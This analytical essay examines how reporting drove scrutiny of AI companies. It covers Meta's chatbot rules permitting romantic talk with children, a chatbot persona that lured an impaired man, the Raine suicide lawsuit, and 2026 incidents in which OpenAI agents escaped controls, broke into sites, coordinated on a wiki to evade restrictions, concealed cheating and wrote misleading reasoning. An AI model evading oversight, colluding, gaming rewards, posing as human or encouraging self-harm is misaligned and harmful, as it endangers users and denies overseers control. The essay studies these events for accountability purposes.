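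The test showed that the fault reached users. A company's rules may not match how its product behaves, and only someone who uses the product can tell. But the conversation alone could not show whether Meta had permitted this behaviour or failed to prevent it. The *Journal* had some internal evidence, reporting that staff had warned that the chatbots would engage in sexual fantasies with minors. Meta called the tests "so manufactured" as to be hypothetical, but it restricted sexual role-play on minors' accounts after the *Journal* presented its findings.

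### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August Reuters published two stories by Horwitz, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces in full. Both drew on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages that staff and contractors consulted when they built and trained the company's chatbots. It classed possible replies as acceptable or unacceptable. A reply was acceptable if nobody needed to correct the model for it, even if it was not a good reply.

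One rule read, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The rules listed as acceptable a reply that admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but they barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to tell someone that healing crystals were a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because Meta did not require its chatbots to give accurate information.

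Early in August, Reuters sent Meta questions about the leaked document, and Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that it was genuine. He also said that after receiving the questions, the company had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. The removal is evidence that the rules had been in use, because Meta would have had little reason to cut passages from a draft it had never adopted.

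According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. This identifies the departments responsible but not the individuals who read the passage about children. Bovens described this as the problem of many hands.

Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but conceded that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta described the passages as a mistake that senior policy staff had never really intended to authorise, but he said the text itself was "crystal clear". That would be an unusual mistake, since the document included sample replies, reasons why each was acceptable and a dividing line at the age of 13. Still, a senior lawyer can approve 200 pages without considering every example. If so,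 Meta's error was poor supervision, and the people training its chatbots were still working from the rules as written.

Meta revised only some of the provisions that Reuters asked about, leaving in place those that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role-play with adults. It also declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not check what it had removed.

### The man who went to meet a chatbot

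The other Reuters story showed why the rules for adults mattered. Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. On Facebook Messenger he chatted with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character Meta itself had created. Its messages turned romantic, repeatedly assured him that Billie was real and gave him an address in New York. On 25 March 2025 he fell near a car park while hurrying in the dark to catch a train there, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

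His family gave Reuters the full transcript, which is only about a thousand words long. A notice at the top said that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Meta's rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still inviting users on dates.

The fall was an accident, and Horwitz acknowledged to Hendrix that it involved a lot of bad luck. But the transcript explains the journey well, because Wongbandue had asked whether Billie was real and where she lived, and the chatbot had answered. A chatbot's contribution to a suicide is harder to establish.

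Robert Mahari, a Stanford researcher quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), worried that policymakers would focus on keeping children away from chatbots and do too little for lonely or confused adults. Most of the official letters that followed were about children.

### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025. His father looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August the family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the *Times* published Kashmir Hill's account of the case the same day.

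According to the newsletter article *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, ChatGPT gave Adam links to expert help but also gave him advice and encouragement to end his life. His parents allege that it coached him. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

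The logs are unusually good evidence. A reporter writing about a suicide usually has to piece together private conversations from what grieving people remember, but here she could read the exact words and see when each message was sent. OpenAI objected that the family's complaint quoted selected extracts that needed more context. That is a fair caution about any lawsuit, and a reporter can address it by reading the whole record. Even then, she can't know what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently, or if he had never used it.

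The case did prompt OpenAI to disclose a general problem with ChatGPT. Shortly after the family sued, the company said that in long exchanges the chatbot did not consistently suggest contacting a mental health service when a user mentioned suicidal thoughts, according to AFP's *US regulator probes AI chatbots over child safety concerns* (2025). This was worse than an isolated bad answer because people in distress may be especially likely to have long conversations.

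The family could also share its evidence without the legal obstacles that face an employee, since nobody had to break a confidentiality agreement or photograph a screen. But the evidence surfaced only after a death, the kind of overt event that Lippmann thought newspapers depended on. Reuters, by contrast, could expose Meta's rule about children without first finding a child the rule had harmed.

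### What officials cited

A citation shows that an official had read the reporting, though not that she would have done nothing without it. These were the main official responses in 2025:

| Date | Response | Reporting cited |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | 28 state attorneys general question Meta | *The Wall Street Journal*, in 24 of 26 footnotes |
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into Meta | Unnamed "reports" |
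| 19 August | Ten senators write to Meta | Both Reuters stories, among others |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general warn 13 AI companies | Reuters, in a footnote |
| 8 September | Senator Ed Markey asks Meta to bar minors from its chatbots | Reuters and the *Journal* |
| 11 September | The FTC orders seven companies to provide information | The *Times*, the *Journal*, Reuters and *The Washington Post*, in commissioners' statements |
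| 13 October | California enacts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | None |

The May letter from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and colleagues from 27 other states took almost all its facts about the chatbots from the *Journal*. The attorneys general quoted the John Cena conversation, asked whether Meta had removed safeguards to allow romantic role-play, and requested answers by 10 June. Meta's rules still permitted romantic conversations with children in early August, and the company removed the permission only after Reuters asked about it.

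Questions from one reporter who had the document therefore achieved more on this point than the tests and a letter from 28 prosecutors. This is most likely because Meta could dismiss a tester's conversation as contrived, but not its own rules. It also knew that Reuters was about to publish them. Meta itself said it made the change after the questions arrived, which makes this one of the clearest cases in which reporting changed a company's conduct.

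Hawley announced his inquiry the day after publication. His letter, reproduced in his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), names no news organisation but clearly draws on the Reuters report, since it repeats the example of the eight-year-old. He demanded every draft of the rules, internal reports of incidents involving minors, and documents showing who had decided to change the rules and when. Reuters could not compel Meta to provide any of these. In September his subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots at which Adam Raine's father testified.

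Meta had withheld its revised rules, so ten senators asked for them in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2025). They also asked for the names of the people or teams who had to approve the original rules.

In his letter, Markey (2025) wrote that he had asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and that the company had disregarded him. He had also asked whether it had studied the chatbots' emotional effects on young people and received no answer. That a senator's warning had no effect two years before the Reuters report supports the claim that oversight depended on the reporting, although Markey had an obvious interest in pointing out that he had been right.

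The August letter from the attorneys general went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) states that the coalition was responding to the revelations about Meta. Replika, a companion service, replied that it had designed its product only for adults, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*.

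Other investigations have a less certain connection to the Reuters stories. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reports that on 18 August Texas opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over privacy and misleading mental health services. Those concerns are closer to 404 Media's finding in April that user-made chatbots on Meta's platforms were posing as licensed therapists. On 15 August, Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas.

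### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which allows such orders for a study even when the agency is not pursuing a particular offence. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) opens with Adam Raine's death, and its footnotes cite the *Times*, the family's complaint, the *Journal* and Reuters. Meador wrote that it was "far from clear" whether and why chatbots behave this way.

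Another commissioner's statement shows how a citation can mislead about causes. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that reports about chatbots and young users had led her to encourage the study, and cited the *Journal*'s story of 26 April and a *Washington Post* article from May. But she also cited two speeches as evidence of her encouragement, and she had given one of them on 22 April, so her interest in a study must have begun before either article appeared. The reporting may still have helped her persuade her colleagues, and the Raine case probably made the inquiry more urgent.

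Holyoak said the FTC wanted to know, among other things, how long users in each age group spend with companion chatbots and how common sexually themed conversations with minors are. Reporters had shown that such conversations occurred, but only the companies had the records needed to count them.

### New rules for teenagers

Within weeks of the August stories, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or suicide or have inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September, including alerts to parents when it detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI announced in October that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

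The August reporting was the main reason Meta changed its written rules. OpenAI introduced its controls so soon after the *Times* story and the lawsuit that nobody can separate their effects. The lawsuit's damages claim would have given the company reason to change its product even without press coverage. The later restrictions came after months of hearings, official letters and further lawsuits, and the press was one influence among many.

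Legislators had also begun work on chatbots before August. Reuters noted in its stories that New York and Maine had passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and Hendrix mentioned pending legislation in California on the day the stories appeared. Publicity may have helped the California bill, SB 243, pass, but it did not give legislators the idea. The law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for companion chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software. People who have been harmed can sue under it.

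Litigation has also advanced on its own. In October 2024, long before the Raine case, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI over his suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, filed in November 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or harmful delusions.

### The Pulitzer Prize

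On 4 May 2026 Horwitz and his Reuters colleague Engen Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting for the chatbot stories and a series on fraudulent advertising. Internal documents cited in that series showed that Meta had projected earning about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". Horwitz again combined documents with a test, buying adverts on Facebook and Instagram that promised an impossible return of 10 per cent a week.

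The series also exposed a weakness of testing from outside. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of adverts to judge how many scams it carried. Meta's staff worked out the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious adverts they found. The documents described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone answered that this was not misleading, because the company removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. But if staff clean up the results of searches that outsiders are known to run, those results no longer indicate how many scams remain elsewhere.

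*Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations* (Ax, 2026) said the investigations had "sparked regulatory probes and litigation around the world". Reuters was describing its own success, but some of the evidence is public. For instance, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands cited Reuters' reporting when suing Meta over scam adverts.

The prize category matters because it rewards staying with a subject, whereas Lippmann complained that the press moves restlessly from one episode to the next. Poynter (2026) reports that the Pulitzer board revived the prize, last awarded in 2006, for "sustained, ongoing coverage" by up to two reporters. Horwitz had covered Meta for six years when he published the chatbot rules. His record shows that a reporter can cover one company long enough to investigate a subject first with test accounts and later through internal documents, and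 that much of the scrutiny of a company with billions of users can depend on one person.

### From a single case to a rate

The obvious objection to both August stories is that a vivid case doesn't show how common the problem is. In a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), 44 attorneys general called their own examples the ones with "media-friendly hooks", but also claimed there were signs of wider harm.

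The objection barely weakens the story about Meta's rules. A company should not tell its staff that chatbots may have romantic conversations with children, however rare those conversations are. The objection is much stronger against any claim that chatbots are causing many deaths, because that claim requires evidence of how often such deaths occur.

Meta told the *Journal* in reply that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02 per cent of its chatbots' responses to users under 18, or one response in 5,000. This rate counts responses, not the teenagers who received them. If such responses were spread at random, a teenager who received 500 responses in a month would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one with sexual content. They are probably clustered, because one sexual conversation contains many of them, and this would make the true share of teenagers affected lower. That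 share can't be calculated from Meta's figure, which also depends on Meta's own definition of sexual content.

OpenAI published a more useful number in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The calculation is:

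800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

So about 1.2 million people a week were having such conversations. Multiplying by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will appear in more than one week.

OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. If its method wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who had no such plans, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The method could also miss people who are planning suicide but never say so explicitly. The estimate suggests that the number is very large, but exactly how large remains quite uncertain.

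Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because it covers only what users wrote, not how the chatbot replied. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and some turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The count would be the same whether ChatGPT persuaded most of them to seek help or made most of them worse.

One would therefore also need to know how often ChatGPT replies badly. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged that its newest model behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9 per cent to 1.2 million people would not give a reliable count of dangerous replies per week. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, so the failure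 rate in ordinary use should be lower, and a reply that fails the test may be unhelpful without being dangerous.

The last step, from a bad reply to a death or injury, is the hardest to measure. Researchers would have to compare similar people who received different replies and find out what happened to them afterwards. A company could not ethically give suicidal users worse answers as an experiment. But when it introduces a new safeguard in one country before another, researchers could compare the two countries if they had health records as well as chat logs. Because suicide is rare, they would need data on a very large number of users to detect a difference.

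A regulator deciding what to require of every chatbot needs these rates. The court hearing the Raine case can decide whether OpenAI was responsible for one death without them, but it has to consider how the product was designed and what part it played in Adam's decision. OpenAI already had the conversations it used to make its estimate, and it published the figure two months after the family sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuit pressured the company to publish, although OpenAI presented the figure as part of its work on improving ChatGPT's replies to people in distress.

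## Undisclosed incidents: OpenAI's agents in 2026

Adam Raine's family found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, but when an AI agent misuses a website, the site's owner may see only a burst of unusual traffic from a data centre. The company running the agent holds most of the evidence, so outsiders rely heavily on incident disclosure, a developer's report that its system behaved in a harmful or unintended way.

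In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents looking for the answers to a test escaped from a test network and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, but did not disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a German website that spring. The public learned of the earlier incident in September from four outside researchers and Reuters.

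### The wiki case by date

DseWiki is a publicly editable German-language wiki for programmers. By 2026 it was nearly abandoned. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen note in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that the site had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

Their best guess is that OpenAI gave the agents a timed task that involved looking things up online. The company let them read the internet but blocked them from writing to it. The agents found a way around the block and used the wiki to exchange answers, pool results and pass on ways to evade their restrictions. The dates up to July in this table come from Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

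| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a wiki's practice page |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and clears them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents start making backup copies of pages as the moderator deletes them |
| 22 June | Activity stops |
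| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Late August | The researchers find the wiki edits |
| 4 September | Reuters and the researchers publish |
| By 5 September | OpenAI confirms the incident |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such cases |

Published totals vary. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported more than 15,000 edits. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reported that the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The researchers' own summary mentions about 18,000 posts, which probably includes posts on other wikis that the agents used.

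### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the wiki while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They concluded that its editors were AI agents because the edits came too fast for people to have made them and focused on the kind of technical questions AI companies set in tests.

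Linking the agents to OpenAI was harder. About half of them used names that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen those names. According to ABC Color's *Agentes de OpenAI usaron una web alemana para comunicarse entre ellos* (2026), 98.5 per cent of the edits came from servers on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use. The best clue was that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki, a dormant German site for programmers that they had little other reason to read.

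The evidence was circumstantial but strong. On the day of publication, an OpenAI spokesperson would not confirm to the Spanish news agency EFE that the agents belonged to the company. OpenAI confirmed it by the next day.

As ProPublica did with its COMPAS data, the researchers published what they had collected, and within hours Willison, a software developer, had turned it into a database that others could search. The main limitation, which the researchers explained, was that they could read only what the agents had written on the wiki, while OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning. They also couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

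Some of the press coverage went further than this evidence allows. Reuters called the agents "rogue" and described them as plotting to evade detection. In the full text of the Reuters story, carried by The Standard, an academic compared the agents' messages to an underground network. The agents did share ways to hide what they were doing, but the wiki doesn't prove that they had anything like a human motive. Willison gives a more modest explanation, that the tasks had a time limit and an agent could finish sooner if it found an existing answer.

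### What Reuters added

The researchers discovered the edits and gave Reuters exclusive access to their report before publication. Reuters added accounts from sources inside or close to OpenAI. Two people said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

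The researchers believe that OpenAI employees found the wiki pages in June, because the agents' activity collapsed a day later. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a blogger who follows AI closely, concludes from the visits from OpenAI's network that the company knew before the Hugging Face attack. That is earlier than "weeks" before September. Perhaps the staff running the task noticed the pages in June and senior officials heard about them later, but nobody has established this.

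The traffic records could suggest that someone at OpenAI had seen the pages, but not that managers had discussed the case or that colleagues had disagreed over how far to investigate. For those claims, Reuters relied on people who had been there or had spoken to those who were. All of these sources were anonymous, and Reuters published no internal document to corroborate their accounts, so this part of the story is less well supported than the part about the wiki.

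Other outlets added to the claim as they repeated it. In Fortune, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. The Reuters story described secrecy and resistance to a wider inquiry, but it did not say that executives had pressured its sources to keep quiet or that all of those sources were employees.

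### OpenAI's denials

OpenAI disputed several parts of the story. It called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident "false". It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach, and that it had worked with outside experts in good faith.

OpenAI's first denial was narrower than the allegation. Reuters had reported resistance to widening the inquiry, and a company can investigate one incident thoroughly while declining to look for others. OpenAI later said more broadly that its lawyers had not discouraged deeper investigation. Four anonymous accounts contradict that statement, and outsiders can't tell which is accurate without seeing the investigators' and lawyers' messages about the matter.

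OpenAI never directly answered the allegation that it had known for weeks. As Nolan noted, its public statement omitted what it had known and when. But according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company then said it had not disclosed the case because the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A company can't decide against disclosing something it doesn't know about, so the explanation supports the central claim of Reuters' sources.

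The explanation is also weak. AI companies had often treated misconduct by agents as a by-product of cybersecurity tests, in which they ask a model to attack things, but nobody had asked the wiki agents to attack anything. If agents also cheat and coordinate during an ordinary web search, the problem is wider than the Hugging Face breach suggested. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI kept the case out of the outside review of that breach by METR and Redwood Research. The omission matters even if the two episodes were technically unrelated, because reviewers trying to explain one swarm would have wanted to know about another.

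OpenAI also complained that both Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication, which left it "unable to meaningfully respond". The complaint is partly fair, because OpenAI had the records that could have disproved the report, and ProPublica's mistake about the Obama campaign's emails shows what can happen when the subject doesn't talk. But the right of reply entitles a subject to hear and answer the allegations, not to read an unpublished document. By the day before publication, OpenAI had analysed enough of the material to argue that the agents' tampering with the site was not hacking, and it ended up confirming the main finding.

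### The disclosure framework

In its X post confirming the incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems behave unexpectedly. It promised a framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*) and published one on 16 September.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which a model behaves contrary to its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag one. The safety and alignment teams then find out what happened, consider whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

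- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days.
- It allows 12 business days for cases that need a minor investigation.
- It sets no deadline for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party.

The last track matters most to the public. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have fallen into it, and the wiki case might well have too, because the agents were using someone else's site. The framework therefore sets its firmest targets for the cases that outsiders have least reason to worry about. This is reasonable, because an investigation that involves another organisation takes longer and early publication could expose an unfixed flaw. But a company could still announce that an incident had happened and give the details later.

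OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case, from October 2025, a model that could not find the information it needed uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it as a source. In another, from April 2026, agents assigned a task using only local files shared those files over the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An unreleased model also passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in all six reports "in the last six months", although the October case was about 11 months old.

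The company warned that the reports were not a full list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs, although it has the logs needed to calculate a rate.

The reporting was probably the main reason for the framework, or at least for its timing. OpenAI promised it in direct response to the wiki story, and it addresses the gap OpenAI itself had cited, the lack of any standard for reporting misbehaviour that falls short of a security breach. The company had been under pressure to be more open since July and might have produced something similar later. Credit is harder to divide between Reuters and the researchers, because they published on the same day and the researchers' data would have become public without press coverage. The accounts from insiders made OpenAI's silence look deliberate, which was harder for the company to explain than an oversight.

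### Who made each incident public

*OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 25 September 2026) reported more than 15 OpenAI incidents that had become public in about two months. Deepa Seetharaman and Jeff Horwitz, by then at Reuters, had both worked on the *Journal*'s Instagram story. Most of the table below comes from that 2026 article. The details of Anthropic's disclosure come from Anadolu Agency, and the date of Hugging Face's announcement comes from OpenAI's technical report on the attack.

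| Incident | Developer | Who first made it public | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | The victim; OpenAI identified its agents five days later | 16 July |
| Break-ins at three organisations during tests | Anthropic | The developer | 30 July |
| Takeover of the German wiki | OpenAI | Researchers, together with Reuters | 4 September |
| Activity on RubyGems, a public software library | OpenAI | Researchers | 11 September |
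| Six cases in the first reports under the framework | OpenAI | The developer | 16 September |
| Break-in at an Australian government health data portal | OpenAI | A government | 23 September |
| Evasion of anti-bot controls at an Australian health institute | OpenAI | Researchers | Week of 21 September |
| Leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users | OpenAI | The developer | 25 September |
| Access to the websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau | OpenAI | The developer | 25 September |
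| Failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education site | OpenAI | Researchers | 25 September |
| Similar behaviour by Google's agents | Google | The developer | After July |
| Similar behaviour by Meta's agents | Meta | The developer | After July |

Developers account for six of the 12 rows, outside researchers for four, and a victim and a government for one each. The press appears in only one row, the wiki, which it shares. OpenAI was first in only three of its nine rows.

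The count depends on how the cases are grouped. If each of OpenAI's six reports had its own row, developers would account for 11 of 17 rows. The last two rows are less certain than the rest. Seetharaman and colleagues say that Google and Meta found similar behaviour after the Hugging Face breach prompted them to look, but they don't say whether either company volunteered the news or was answering a question.

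A company can be the first to disclose an incident and still disclose it late. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic and Meta reported incidents months after they occurred. Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, described agents probing government websites, and OpenAI issued its statement about the SEC and the Census Bureau late the same day, so it may have been responding to pressure. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to either agency's site.

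The table is evidence against the strong claim that oversight depends on journalists, if that means journalists find the incidents. Researchers who can read server logs were better at finding them. The *Times* and Reuters broke the chatbot stories of 2025 using a family's records and a leaked rulebook, but a misbehaving agent leaves traces in edit histories and network addresses, and few newsrooms employ anyone who routinely searches those.

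Reporters contributed more on how OpenAI handled the incidents. One person told Seetharaman and colleagues that the company had found roughly two dozen cases by mid-September. Ten days later, the public list was still shorter. Two others said that lawyers shaped the investigation and that it was unusually closed to the rest of the staff. None of this appears in server logs, and a reader who knew only about the incidents might have assumed that OpenAI was publishing each one as it found it.

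The Australian case shows that a company can technically disclose an incident without informing the people who need to know. OpenAI discovered in August that its agents had broken into the health portal in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public at the United Nations on 23 September, and said he had told Sam Altman that the way OpenAI disclosed it was unacceptable. OpenAI had introduced its framework, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency, a week before Albanese's announcement.

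### What European law required

Sources disagree on whether the European Union's AI Act gave OpenAI a deadline for reporting the wiki case. Nolan wrote that Article 55 of the act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* correctly quotes the act as requiring a report "without undue delay". Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models and sets no specific number of days. The 15-day and two-day limits are in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants.

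Fixed deadlines for general-purpose models come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI signed and that companies can use to show they are complying with the act. The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

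The wiki case fits none of the code's categories well. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was slight, since people edited the site only about twice a year. The case comes closest to the cybersecurity category. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Even if Olejnik is right, an attempt against a dormant wiki is hard to describe as a *serious* breach. Constantin also concluded that the case did not fit the categories cleanly.

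So the code probably set no deadline for reporting the wiki, and the act itself probably imposed no duty to report it. This is uncertain because the act defines a serious incident by its consequences, and neither a court nor the European Commission has ruled on how that definition applies to a swarm of agents that evades its controls without doing much damage. If regulators decided that the case counted, testimony from Reuters' sources could help to establish a breach by OpenAI. The sources said that officials had known for weeks, and the code's deadlines run from the time a company learns of its model's involvement.

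Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI reported the case anyway. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. Nolan, like many others, took this to mean a report on the wiki. But in the remarks EFE quotes, Regnier does not say which incident the report concerned, and he would not say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident, but not the wiki, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. A spokesperson also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right because it is more specific and fits Regnier's wording.

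The Commission could at least request information once its powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. By 1 September it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was examining the wiki case. However, filing a report with the AI Office does not make an incident public, so even if OpenAI had filed one in June, the owners of DseWiki and the public might still not have learned of the incident.

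### The gap in American law

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

The closest legal requirement is California's SB 53, which requires developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and the act sets a high threshold for what counts as one. Agents that cheated on a web search would be unlikely to meet that test. The act also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so journalists could not have learned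 about the wiki by requesting them.

After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, both Democrats, had already written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. If OpenAI's staff had indeed found the wiki pages in June, a truthful answer would probably have included the wiki. The representatives could not compel an answer, because a letter from individual members is only a request and their party did not control the House. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

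Bovens's distinction between informing a forum and facing its judgement applies awkwardly here, because Congress could not question OpenAI about a wiki it didn't know existed. Once Reuters had published, Ryan could point to a specific incident that the company had left out, a stronger complaint than an unanswered letter. But publication gave him no new legal power, and OpenAI's framework remained voluntary. The company said it was working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government.

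Johnston wants legislators to extend the existing laws so that the public hears about the next incident whichever company causes it. The threshold for reporting is hard to set. A model may make up a source or exceed its instructions many times a day, and reporting every instance would make the serious ones hard to find. A rule based on proven harm would have missed the wiki incident. Legislators might instead require a report whenever an agent gets past a control meant to keep it off outside systems, regardless of the damage. This would have covered both the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, and a company could not avoid reporting a case by deciding that nothing serious had come of it.

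### Models that outsiders cannot test

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most advanced internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were arguing about whether to keep future models internal, and whether to train them at all.

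Her sources gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, much as the wiki agents did. Second, researchers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

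Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they make it less likely that the story reflects one employee's grudge. But the companies employ thousands of people, and "many employees" doesn't specify how many. The most worried employees may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter, although talking is risky, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October had shown. The article is more cautious than its headline, which calls the models "too powerful to ever release", since some of the insiders thought the problems could be solved.

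On-the-record sources support some of the account. OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September, found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning revealed about possible misbehaviour. Two days before the Axios story, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the advance of the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged pausing some internal training and had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

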